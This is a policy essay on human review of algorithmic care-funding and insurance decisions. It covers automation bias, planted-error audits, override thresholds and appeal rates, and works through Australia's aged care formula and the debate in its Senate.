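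*To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of this idea. Its 199 participants chose ingredients to swap in a meal, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it straight away with an ordinary explanation.

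Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to reduce over-reliance, so an agency that chose its software by surveying its staff might reject the version that works best. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so they may do least for the reviewers who most need them. The participants' task, swapping ingredients, is much easier than judging whether a frail man can live alone, so the results may not apply to such decisions.

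Deciding first also takes longer. If comparing the two levels adds 2 minutes to a 10-minute review, the reviewer gets through 40 cases a day instead of 48. She may also become attached to her written answer. The Dutch police officers followed advice that agreed with them, so reviewers who decide first could go from trusting the software too much to trusting themselves too much. That would make decisions worse if the software were usually right. It makes most sense to use this method first for adverse decisions, where a wrong approval can leave someone without help.

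Another approach is to interrupt the reviewer with a question. For example, the software might block a cut in someone's care until the reviewer has recorded what has changed since the last assessment. Because the answer should be somewhere in the file, this question is harder to click through than "Have you considered all the evidence?" The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests such control questions, and varying how the software presents its results so that the work doesn't become routine. It warns that a different presentation may change the decision, in which case two people with the same needs could get different decisions.

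### Showing reasons and missing facts

Regulators often recommend that software explain its output. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, includes plain-language reasons and confidence scores. Experiments give mixed results on whether seeing the software's reasoning helps reviewers find mistakes in it.

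In one study that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation. In another study, explanations did not change how much Dutch police officers trusted recommendations. But EDPS also cites research suggesting that explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from getting the answer right.

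Simple explanations therefore helped in some studies and did harm in others. The difference may be whether the reviewer can use the explanation to check the output. "Level 4 because of her age and medical history" sounds plausible whether or not the level is right. "Level 4 because her function score is 25; a score of 24 would give level 7" prompts the reviewer to recheck the answers about washing, dressing and walking. Australia's formula could easily produce the second kind of explanation, because its cutoffs are public. A predictive model can't always do so, and its confidence score may reassure the reviewer too much.

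Showing reviewers what information the software lacked would also help. The screen could say that the assessment took place by telephone, that the assessor skipped the incontinence scale, or that nobody spoke to the daughter. The experiments with clinicians and police officers tested reasons, not lists of gaps, so this suggestion rests mainly on common sense.

Reviewers would soon scroll past a long list of missing answers on every file, so the software should highlight only those that could change the result. It can find them by recalculating with each possible answer. In the Australian queue, for example, an older woman might have four points and no recorded answer about whether she lives alone. A reviewer could check this with one phone call, and if she does live alone, she belongs in Urgent instead of High.

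### Protected time

The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks after demanding decisions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version of the Dutch guidance also requires manageable workloads.

Giving each of the 240 cases 10 minutes would take 2,400 minutes a day, which is the work of five reviewers. An agency that can afford only one should decide openly which cases she will review properly. If 40 of the 240 are refusals or cuts, she can spend 400 minutes on those and use the remaining 80 to check eight of the other 200. The agency would then know that 192 cases had no review. If she instead spent 2 minutes on each case, the agency could tell the public that a person had reviewed all 240, even though she had not had time to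 review them properly.

Protected time doesn't guarantee careful review. A reviewer may still accept the output after a minute and not use the remaining time to check it.

### Independence from cost targets

Reviewers need some independence from whoever saves money from a refusal. According to EDPS, employees in the Joint Research Centre's study tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests. Abolishing a written target, such as the one naviHealth allegedly set, may therefore not be enough if reviewers still know what the company prefers.

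A stronger separation would place reviewers in a unit whose managers aren't responsible for the care budget. When assessing its reviewers, the unit could count approving too much care as a mistake, as well as approving too little. EDPS also discusses researcher Johann Laux's proposal to rotate people through supervisory roles or limit their terms, so that they don't grow too close to the institution.

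These arrangements have drawbacks. Reviewers in a separate unit may know less about which services are available in a particular town, and rotation moves people to other jobs when they have become good at reviewing. Reviewers with no responsibility for the budget may also approve more care than it covers. The Joint Research Centre's finding shows that reviewers respond to their employer's interests, but it isn't evidence that a separate unit would prevent this.

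### Why the override rate isn't enough

The override rate, or how often reviewers override the software, is the easiest figure for an agency to measure. The final Dutch guidance includes it among the figures that organisations should monitor. It is a useful start but very easy to misread. In the table below, two invented agencies each handle 1,000 cases and have an override rate of 2%, and every override is correct.

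| | Good system, careful reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 0 | 80 |

The override rate does not distinguish these agencies. The same uncertainty applies to VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure does not show whether the officers agreed after careful thought or had stopped thinking about the recommendations.

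A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because it could come from vigilant reviewers, overconfident reviewers or a bad algorithm. The EDPS says that an institution shouldn't deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. Setting a target for overrides could make decisions worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct results.

### Planting known errors

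An agency can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by deliberately including wrong outputs among those they review. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends a similar test for algorithmic decisions, which it calls "mystery shopping".

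In home care, an agency could take a closed case, remove the person's name and change one answer. The notes might show that a woman uses a wheelchair indoors, while the altered questionnaire records that she climbs stairs without help. The software would calculate a level from the false answer, and the case would join the reviewer's normal queue. The agency would have to make sure that no letter went out and no real person's care changed.

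Suppose 50 of a reviewer's next 1,000 cases contain a known error and she catches 10 of them. Her measured detection rate is 20%, but because 50 errors is a small sample, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Even at 33%, she would miss about two-thirds of the errors.

The result also helps to interpret her overrides of genuine cases. If she overrode 19 of the 950, her override rate was 2%. If all 19 overrides were right and she caught about a fifth of real errors, as she did of planted ones, there were about 95 real errors and she missed 76. This is a rough estimate, because planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. For example, an invented contradiction about a wheelchair is easier to notice than a man overstating how well he manages out of pride.

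The agency also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who overrode every case would catch all 50 planted errors but do a great deal of harm in the other 950 cases. Clinicians who don't know what she decided should therefore check a sample of the genuine cases she overrode.

At 10 minutes each, 50 planted cases take 500 minutes, or a little more than one working day in about 21. They give the reviewer practice at finding errors, which is useful because, as EDPS notes, people become less vigilant when real failures are rare. In its checklist, EDPS also proposes recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, and it limits the exercise to situations where planting errors won't harm anybody or make the reviewers perform worse.

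Testing reviewers with planted errors requires knowing the right answer. This is simple for a false entry but much harder for a result that follows correctly from accurate answers and still gives too little help. For those cases, a panel of clinicians could agree in advance on a few results that are clearly too low and that an attentive reviewer should notice, such as an entry-level package for a physically fit man whose dementia makes him unsafe alone.

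### Logs, repeat reviews and comparisons

A log can show how a reviewer reached a decision, as well as what she decided. It should record the software's original output, the reviewer's first judgement if she made one, her final decision and reasons, how long she had the case open, and which documents she opened. If she approved 200 cuts in an afternoon without opening any doctors' letters, the agency can tell that something is wrong without planting an error. But if she did open the letters, the log doesn't prove that she reviewed the cases properly, because she may not have read them.

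Logs can also make things worse, as they did in Poland. If managers examine only the overrides, reviewers soon learn that approving is safer. Under the EDPS's checklist, the agency would check a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, covering different types of outcome. The agency could also check approvals as closely as overrides and ask for a written reason for both. Disagreeing would then bring reviewers no extra work or scrutiny, although approvals would take longer. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that any monitoring can discourage reviewers from openly questioning an algorithm, so it matters how managers carry it out and explain it.

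A random sample can include too few cases from a small group. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 100 concern people with dementia who live alone, a 10% sample will contain only about 10 of them. It's better to sample such groups more heavily. As the EDPS points out, checking after the fact also comes too late for someone who has already gone weeks without care. Nor does it directly help people whose cases aren't selected.

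In a repeat review, a second person judges the same case. If she sees the first reviewer's decision, it becomes another anchor. EDPS describes an alternative in which two people judge the case at the same time without knowing each other's answers. This takes twice as much staff time, but it can reveal errors that nobody planted. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 wrong outputs in a set of cases and the other finds 15, with 10 found by both. The second reviewer caught half of the errors that the first one found, which suggests that she caught about half of all the errors. The total would then be about 30, of which the two reviewers together found 25. The real number is probably higher, because both tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

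How often two reviewers agree is a poor measure of review quality by itself. If each overrides 2% of cases at random, they will agree on about 96% of cases because they both approve nearly everything.

Comparing reviewers works best when the agency assigns cases at random. If one reviewer then overrides 5 out of 500 cases and another overrides 40, differences between their cases are unlikely to explain the gap. The agency still can't tell from override rates alone which reviewer is right, since the better bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. It would have to compare how many planted errors each reviewer catches and how many correct results each one changes.

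The agency can also hide the software's output in a random selection of cases and compare the same reviewers' decisions with and without it. If reviewers choose a higher level than the software in 12 of 50 cases when they can't see its answer, but in only 1 of 50 when they can, the output is influencing them. A panel that hasn't seen the output would then need to review those cases to find out whether the influence is making the decisions better or worse.

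## When should a reviewer be able to override the output?

Even a reviewer with time, training and the full file will often be unsure whether a result is wrong. She may think there is a one in three chance that a woman's funding level is too low. How sure she needs to be before raising it depends on how much harm she would do by raising it wrongly or by wrongly leaving it alone. The law should decide how much power to give her based on how often reviewers like her turn out to be right.

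### How sure does she need to be?

Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the result gives the person too little support. Let U be the harm of leaving that error in place, and O the harm of raising support for someone whose result was right. If she leaves the result alone, the expected harm is q × U. If she raises it, the expected harm is (1 − q) × O. Raising the result does less harm when:

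q > O / (O + U)

If under-assessing and over-assessing a client are equally bad, the reviewer should raise the result when it is more likely than not to be too low, which is a threshold of 0.5. If under-assessment does four times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.2. Suppose she has ten clients and thinks each has a 20% chance of being under-assessed. On average, raising all ten results would avoid 8 units of harm by helping two people and cause 8 units by giving the other eight more than they need. At 30%, it would avoid 12 units and cause 7.

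A reviewer can therefore be right to raise a level even when she thinks it is probably correct. Doctors do much the same when they send a patient with chest pain for tests that will probably find nothing.

Proposals for overrides often set a much higher threshold. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, asked that assessors at least be able to override decisions "when they are clearly wrong". If an assessor took "clearly" to mean 80% sure, a man with a 60% chance of being under-assessed would keep his result. That standard makes sense only if wrongly raising a result does four times as much harm as leaving one too low.

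The harms also differ between people. U is larger for someone who lives alone, has a carer close to collapse or has only months to live. O includes the money spent, between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year for one funding level. If the budget is fixed, that money comes from somebody else who needs care, so O also has to include the harm to that person of waiting longer. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 Australians were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story.

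Suppose U is 4 and a wrong increase would do 1 unit of harm if taxpayers paid for it. If the budget is fixed, the increase instead makes another man wait longer, which does 2 units of harm. Raising O from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 0.2 to one third. That is still too low, because a correct increase also delays him. Subtracting the harm to him leaves a correct increase worth only 2 units, which raises the threshold to 0.5.

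An assessor can't work out the threshold for an override during a home visit, because she doesn't know who is next in the queue or how long an increase would delay them. The government can estimate both, so it makes more sense for the government to set the threshold and for the assessor to judge only how likely it is that the result is too low. Someone then needs to check her judgements. If she puts the chance at 30% in each of 100 cases and independent clinicians find only 10 of the results too low, she is overestimating.

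### A thousand results

A rule for when to override a single result doesn't settle whether reviewers should have that power at all, because some of them will use it badly. Suppose a formula produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are too low. Reviewers with a broad power to override correct 60 of those and wrongly raise 45 of the other 900. Because 45 is three quarters of 60, the power helps overall if leaving a result too low does more than three quarters as much harm as wrongly raising one.

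A narrower power might let reviewers raise a result only if they can identify a specific, checkable fact that the questionnaire missed. They would correct fewer errors, perhaps 30, but make only 5 wrong increases. The table compares the two powers, first with this formula and then with a better one that sets only 20 results too low. Under each power, reviewers are assumed to find the same share of errors, and wrongly raise the same share of correct results, whichever formula they check. All the figures are invented. The last two columns show the harm avoided minus the harm caused, in units of O.

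| Power | Results too low | Corrected | Wrongly raised | Net benefit if U = O | Net benefit if U = 4O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 195 |
| Narrow | 100 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 115 |
| Broad | 20 | 12 | 49 | −37 | −1 |
| Narrow | 20 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 19 |

When there are 100 errors to find, the broad power leads to 30 more corrections and 40 more wrong increases than the narrow one. It is the better choice if under-assessment does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrong increase. When there are only 20 errors to find, equally skilled reviewers with the broad power do slightly more harm than good, even if under-assessment is four times as harmful as a wrong increase.

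A fixed budget also favours the narrow power. If every increase, right or wrong, does 2 units of harm to somebody in the queue, the broad power's 105 increases avoid 240 units of harm and cause 210, a net reduction of 30. The narrow power's 35 increases avoid 120 and cause 70, a net reduction of 50.

Nobody has measured these figures for home care, and the studies of bail judges and child-protection workers have conflicting findings. But the calculation suggests that a government should give assessors the most freedom when a formula is new and untested, then narrow it if checks show that the formula has become accurate. Australia removed assessors' power to override on the day its new formula began to determine people's funding.

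### Limits on the power

A free override lets the reviewer act on anything she thinks relevant. Limiting the grounds for override can keep out vague hunches, but the grounds need careful wording. Senator David Pocock, an independent, told parliament about a woman in her 70s whom he called Donna (OpenAustralia, *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill*, 2026). She had been getting lost in her neighbourhood, was not eating and was in hospital with confusion and an infection. The algorithm gave her level 1, which Pocock said was less than two hours of care a week, and she stayed in hospital because she could not safely go home.

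Pocock heard the story from a constituent, and it doesn't include Donna's scores. If it is accurate, an override limited to facts missing from the questionnaire might not have helped her, because the questionnaire already asks about cognition and the problem would have been how little those answers counted. To cover this kind of error, a ground for override has to let the reviewer judge the result, for example by asking whether the person could live safely at home with that amount of care. Assessors will disagree about that more often than about whether a neighbour is moving away, so a ground broad enough to cover Donna's case will also allow more wrong increases.

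Lawmakers must also decide whether reviewers may lower a result. The same reasoning sets the threshold, with the harms reversed. If under-assessment is four times as bad as a wrong increase, a reviewer should be more than 80% sure that a result is too high before she cuts it. Allowing only increases is simpler, and nobody would lose support because an assessor disliked them. But overrides could then only add to spending, and a government that runs short of money may tighten the formula for everyone, including people whose assessors never override.

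HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reports a story from a Facebook group for home care workers. A carer's parents had both survived strokes and had similar impairments, but one got level 2 after a telephone assessment and the other got level 7. If the account is right, at least one result was probably wrong, and it isn't obvious which. An override that could only raise levels could correct a mistaken level 2 but not a mistaken level 7. A reasonable compromise would let an assessor raise a level on her own but require a second person to agree before she lowers one.

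Requiring a second person to approve increases as well can block correct ones and cause delay. Suppose assessors propose the 60 correct and 45 wrong increases from the example above, and a second reviewer accepts 48 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones. If U is four times O, the net benefit falls from 195 to 174, before counting any harm from delay. With the fixed budget, it rises from 30 to 60, because each wrong increase she stops leaves money for somebody in the queue. The second reviewer is more useful for large increases, such as those of two levels or more, because they take more money from other people. She works from the file, so she needs the assessor's account of the visit.

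Written reasons make that check possible. A reason such as "He dresses himself, but left the gas on twice last week, according to his daughter" gives the person checking a fact and a source they can phone, whereas "clinical judgement" gives them nothing to verify. The older person also needs the reasons to understand or challenge the decision.

### When software chooses the cases

All these designs depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. An agency can also have software send unusual cases to a reviewer.

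The simplest method is a rejection rule, under which a predictive model decides the cases it can predict with high confidence and passes the rest to a person. For example, a model might estimate the probability that someone needs the higher of two levels of care. It would grant the higher level above 90% and the lower level below 10%, and a person would decide everything in between. The agency can set these cutoffs by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake and the reviewer is almost always right, a person should review any case in which the model has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

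Reviewers make more than the occasional mistake, and a rejection rule does not account for which cases they judge well or badly. A method called "learning to defer" does. Developers train the system on past cases for which they have both the reviewer's decision and the right answer, so it can estimate whether the model or the reviewer is more likely to be right about each new case. In this invented example, the rejection rule sends the reviewer any case in which the model is less than 80% likely to be right.

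| Applicant | Chance the model is right | Chance the assessor is right | Rejection rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman recovering from a broken hip | 70% | 65% | Assessor decides | Model decides |
| Physically fit man with dementia | 85% | 95% | Model decides | Assessor decides |

The rejection rule sends the assessor a case that she would judge slightly less accurately than the model, and withholds a case that she would judge more accurately. Learning to defer avoids both mistakes if the estimates are sound.

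Neither method deals well with errors that the system makes confidently, because the software chooses cases using only the information it has. If no record mentions neighbours, a blind man whose neighbour is about to stop cooking for him gets the same confident estimate as one whose neighbour will continue. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 150 results the system treats as uncertain. Even if reviewers judged all 150 perfectly, the other 60 errors would go through.

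Learning to defer also needs a record of right answers, which home care doesn't have. If developers trained the system on the formula's own levels instead, it would learn that the formula was always correct.

A points table doesn't produce a probability, so an agency would have to use another sign of doubt, such as how close a score is to a cutoff. In Australia, a reviewer would then get many cases with function scores of 24 or 25, where one point can change funding by three levels. She would not get the case of a man with dementia and a function score of 46, because he is five points from the next band.

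An agency could write a separate rule for people like Donna that refers anyone in hospital with cognitive impairment for review if their result is level 1 or lower. Rules like this are cheap and don't depend on relatives who keep challenging the result, but an agency can only write them for types of error it already knows about. Assessors therefore also need a way to refer a case that the software treats as routine.

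### Three proposals for Australia

The government's rapid review of the priority mechanism in June 2026 did not cover human oversight, as Egan reported in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (2026). Within five months, three proposals appeared for letting someone change a result.

| | Senate bill | Ombudsman's recommendation | Government's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the result | The assessor | The assessment delegate | The head of the health department, after a delegate refers the case |
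| Ground | Professional judgement | The outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | Exceptional circumstances |
| Position in early December 2026 | Passed the Senate, stalled in the House | The department has "noted" it | Due to begin in January 2027 |

#### The Senate bill

Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, brought the bill with Pocock and Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens. According to its explanatory memorandum, the assessor "retains authority to record an assessment outcome based on their professional judgment". Neither the tool nor the rules could limit that discretion. Decision notices would have to explain how the algorithm and the assessor's judgement each affected the outcome. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm had got their classification wrong could ask for a new assessment.

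Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* describes the override power as applying when the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. The wording it quotes is broader and would seem to let an assessor lower a result too. The power would also have to bind delegates, or they would still have to change an assessor's higher level back to the tool's.

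Senator Nita Green gave the government's case against the bill. Assessors had wide discretion under the old home care program, and Green said people with very similar needs got very different results. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages nationally at level 4, then the highest level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Allman-Payne replied that a difference between states doesn't prove unfairness, because people in some places may have more complex needs.

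She is right that the percentages alone can't settle it, but a gap that large is hard to explain by need. HelloCare also reports that one provider, Flexi Care, saw almost no refusals of higher funding before November 2025 and a 37% refusal rate since. Critics take this as evidence that the algorithm is too strict, but it could equally mean that assessors used to approve nearly every request. To find out, the department could compare people in different states who gave the same answers. That would show how much of the old difference between states came from assessors, though not which assessors were right.

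Green also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent care funding that had built up in people's accounts by the time the new law began. This money is weaker evidence that assessments were generous, because people also leave funding unspent when they can't find a provider. When an MP later raised a A$1.4 billion underspend under the current government, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity, according to Head Topics.

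Cost was the government's other main objection. Rae put it at A$6 billion to A$11 billion and said people would wait about five months longer for care. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated. The cost estimate is high but possible, depending on the period it covers. According to Aged Care Insite, Rae said assessors completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, or about 500,000 a year. If assessors raised a tenth of the people assessed in a year, about 50,000, by one funding level, the extra care would cost roughly A$265 million to A$1 billion in the first year. If they raised another 50,000 people each year and everyone kept the increase, the total over four years would be between A$2.7 billion and A$10 billion.

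Allman-Payne argued that the expected cost supports her view that the tool exists to save money. An override would cost that much only if the government expected assessors to raise many results. Assessors might do so because the formula gives too little, because they are too generous, or both, and the estimate doesn't show which. Ruston told the Senate that the bill was "not about changing eligibility or increasing funding levels", but the point of an override is that some people will get more. Supporters of the bill would have a stronger case if they said where the money should come from.

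The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 20 on 2 July. It then went to the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Aged Care Insite reported that by August the bill had stalled there after Labor moved to shut down debate. On 18 August the Senate backed a non-binding motion demanding that the government abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026).

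#### The Ombudsman's recommendation

According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman would limit the delegate's power to the two grounds in the table. This is narrower than the bill because a delegate would need a reason connected to the person's care, not just a preference for another level.

A "clinically inappropriate" test is narrower than a "best interests" test, but how much narrower depends on how officials read "best interests". Almost anyone who struggles at home would be better off with more money for care, so a literal reading would cover nearly every applicant. "Clinically inappropriate" is a better test under a limited budget, because a result can be less than ideal without being clinically inappropriate. The department would still have to define the phrase. One definition would be that the person could not stay safely at home with the care that the assigned funding level would buy.

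The Ombudsman would give the power to override to delegates, who usually haven't met the older person. That helps consistency, since a delegate sees many assessors' cases, but evidence from other fields better supports overrides by the person who made the visit. Under this proposal, a delegate could at least accept the level the assessor recommends.

#### The government's route

On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae announced his own route for overriding a result. A delegate could escalate a case to the System Governor (the health department secretary's title under aged care law), who could then change the result. Rae expected this to help only a "small number of people for whom the tool doesn't neatly capture their needs". Green told the Senate that it would apply in "extenuating circumstances" and would protect people without the costs of the bill. The government confirmed the route on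 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman published his report.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people challenge decisions, called the escalation pathway "a sensible approach". The network also wanted advocates to be involved and asked how people could appeal. Other sector leaders wanted professional judgement to apply to every assessment. According to Socialmag, the Ombudsman welcomed the pathway but doubted that it was enough.

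A small route would need only about nine full-time officials if delegates referred 1% of 500,000 assessments a year and each took three hours. But limiting it to "exceptional" cases excludes common types of case, which can also go wrong. If the formula gives too little to most physically fit people with dementia, none of them is exceptional. An official who applied the word strictly would have to turn them away, although their results may be the most likely to be wrong.

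The Senate bill would allow an assessor to raise such a man's level after the visit if she thought it was too low. The Ombudsman's proposal would require her to persuade a delegate that the result was clinically inappropriate. Under the government's route, she would have to persuade a delegate that his circumstances were exceptional, and the delegate would then have to persuade the secretary's office. The secretary also runs the department that manages the program's budget, so the final decision would not be independent of the people responsible for funding the program.

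The Senate committee examining Support at Home supported the bill's position in its interim report in November. One of its 19 recommendations was an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. According to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*, the committee criticised the government's new mechanism for people with complex needs as too inflexible at that stage. Allman-Payne chairs the inquiry and co-sponsored the bill, so the committee's support for an override was unsurprising. Labor senators said they would wait for the final report before commenting, and the committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027.

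Combining parts of the three proposals would work better than using any one alone. The assessor could propose a higher level and give her reasons. The delegate could approve it if the calculated level was clinically inappropriate, and the secretary's office could handle only the cases on which they disagreed. Most decisions would then involve both the assessor who met the person and a delegate who hadn't, without the wait for a senior official. The government could later narrow the ground for approving a higher level if independent checks showed that most increases were unnecessary.

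### Changing the answers instead

Assessors who can't override a result can still change the answers used to produce it. HelloCare reports that one worker in the Facebook group, who was both an assessor and a delegate, described manipulating inputs to get better results for clients. The worker recorded what clients could or couldn't do alone and left out the help they got from family and friends. The worker had also seen other assessors enter clinically inaccurate information, and could see that it affected the outcome.

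This is one anonymous account, so it can't show how common the practice is, but the practice would work under the funding formula. A woman with a function score of 20, a needs met score of 29 and no significant compounding factors gets level 5. If the assessor leaves out the daughter who cooks and does the washing, and the needs met score falls to 22, the woman gets level 7.

Some of this is legitimate judgement. If the daughter is exhausted and about to stop, an assessor might reasonably decide not to count on her. But if the daughter will clearly carry on, leaving her out is a hidden override. It can help a woman who would get too little support if her answers were accurate, but nobody records a reason or checks whether it was justified. She gets the extra help only if her assessor is willing to misstate her situation.

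A false record can also hurt her later. A care worker may plan visits around the wrong account of what she can do, and an honest assessor may record an improvement that never happened. A delegate who notices the mistake can send the questionnaire back, and the woman then returns to level 5 with no lawful way to argue that it was too low.

False answers also make the formula harder to repair. Suppose assessors regularly understate what physically fit people with dementia can do, to get them a reasonable level of support. The department's data will then show people with poor physical function receiving suitable support. The formula will seem to work for people with dementia, and nobody examining the data will see that the formula fails when assessors answer accurately.

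Pocock told the Senate that when senators asked how the algorithm worked, officials said they could not reveal it because people might game the system. Secrecy would do little to stop assessors from gaming it, because they fill in the same form every day and can learn which answers matter, and the cutoffs are already public.

The department could check its own records for altered answers. In a large population, function scores of 24 and 25 should be about equally common. If 1,000 people a month scored 24 or 25, and the split changed from 500 each to 700 on 24 and 300 on 25 after November 2025, assessors would probably have moved about 200 people across the threshold, from 25 to 24. Assessments from 2024–25, before these scores determined funding, would give a baseline. The test would not identify which people were moved or show that their original results were fair.

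A lawful override should make assessors less likely to record false answers, because they could record the truth and still get their clients enough help. It won't end the practice if the lawful route is much harder. Changing one answer takes a few seconds and needs nobody's agreement, while the government's route requires a delegate and the secretary's office to agree that the case is exceptional.

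### Using overrides to correct the rules

An override helps one person. If the agency logs overrides and investigates why they are unusually common in some groups, it can also help people whose assessors never overrode the output.

Suppose assessors override 2% of all results but 30% of those for physically fit people with dementia. The agency could choose 100 people at random from that group, whether or not their results were overridden, and ask a panel of clinicians to decide what level each should get. The panel would not see the calculated level or the assessor's. If the panel's level is higher than the formula's for 60 of them, the formula needs to change, and the change will also help people whose assessors missed the problem. If it is higher for only 5, assessors probably share a mistaken belief about dementia and need better guidance.

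Automatically refitting the formula to the levels that assessors chose would copy their mistakes, though it would be quicker. If assessors raised 20% of results when a relative attended the assessment and 5% when the person was alone, although the two groups needed the same care, a formula fitted to those decisions could give more to people with involved families. Overrides are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but the panel's judgement is a better basis for changing the formula.

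After an amendment, overrides for that group should fall. If they don't, the change was too small or addressed the wrong problem. If overrides fall almost to zero across the whole system, and planted errors and repeat reviews show that assessors are still checking, the government has a reason to consider narrowing the power to override.

Assessors also need to trust the agency with the record of their overrides. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to enforce its current limits on overrides through its contracts with assessment organisations. Although contracts are a natural way to enforce a ban, using them to police overrides once they are allowed would make it harder to learn from them. An organisation that expects overrides to count against its contract will discourage its staff from using them, and assessors who still disagree with a result can change an answer instead,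 which the log won't show.

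## Can a right of appeal replace review before the decision?

All three Australian proposals would let someone change a result before it takes effect. A government could instead let the software's result take effect and have its reviewers check it only when an older person objects.

### The case for reviewing on request

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and a proper review takes an hour. Reviewing every decision would take about six full-time staff. If only 400 people appeal, the agency could spend five hours on each appeal, including phone calls to the family and the doctor, and use a fifth of the time needed to review every decision.

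Most people also have no reason to want a second review. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy research group KFF, insurers approved more than 90% of requests in full. A human check of those approvals would mainly have made patients wait. Someone who appeals can also tell the reviewer what is wrong, whereas a reviewer checking before the decision has to find the mistake in a file.

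Relying on appeals instead of prior review works only if wrongly treated people appeal before the harm is done. If 1,000 people wrongly refused care appealed and won at the average rates for Medicare Advantage in 2024, appeals would correct about 93 of the refusals. A reviewer who checked every refusal beforehand and caught one error in ten would prevent 100, although she would need far more time and might approve some unnecessary care. People with wrong refusals may appeal more often than others, but even if they were twice as likely to appeal, appeals would correct only about 186.

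### How often people appeal and win

Medicare Advantage insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions at least partly. That makes about 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. Most members are 65 or over, so the figures are fairly direct evidence about older people. But KFF could not break them down by type of care, so they don't show how often people appeal a refused nursing facility stay.

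The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict allege a much lower figure, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. It probably came from a matching earlier KFF finding about 2021 claims under Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people under 65. It is a poor guide to Medicare Advantage, where the current rate is nearly 60 times as high. The newer figure weakens the families' claim, but almost nine in ten refusals still go unchallenged.

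KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. The drop from 80.7% may not be real, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers. KFF also weighted it by membership, so an insurer with many members and few appeals counts for more than it did in the earlier figure. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received.

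In traditional Medicare in 2022, the most recent year with comparable figures, people appealed 6.4% of refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals. The results varied widely by service. People appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won about a quarter of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment but won 63.9% of the time, perhaps because only people with very strong cases appealed.

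Australia's aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in March 2026 that people had requested reviews of 800 out of 180,000 assessments (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive*, 2026). Officials also gave a Senate hearing the figure of 800 requests. The Medical Republic reports that the department had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13% of those finalised.

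The 13% compares with 59% in Aged Care Guide's later figures, or 24% if withdrawn and invalid requests are counted too. If the 181 finalised requests also included withdrawals, 13% understates how often reviewers changed a result they had considered.

| Program and period | Share appealed | Share of appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of refusals | 80.7% |
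| Medicare Advantage, six large insurers, non-urgent requests, 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% of refusals | 28.7% |
| Australian aged care, November 2025 to about March 2026 | 0.4% of all assessments | 13% of those finalised |

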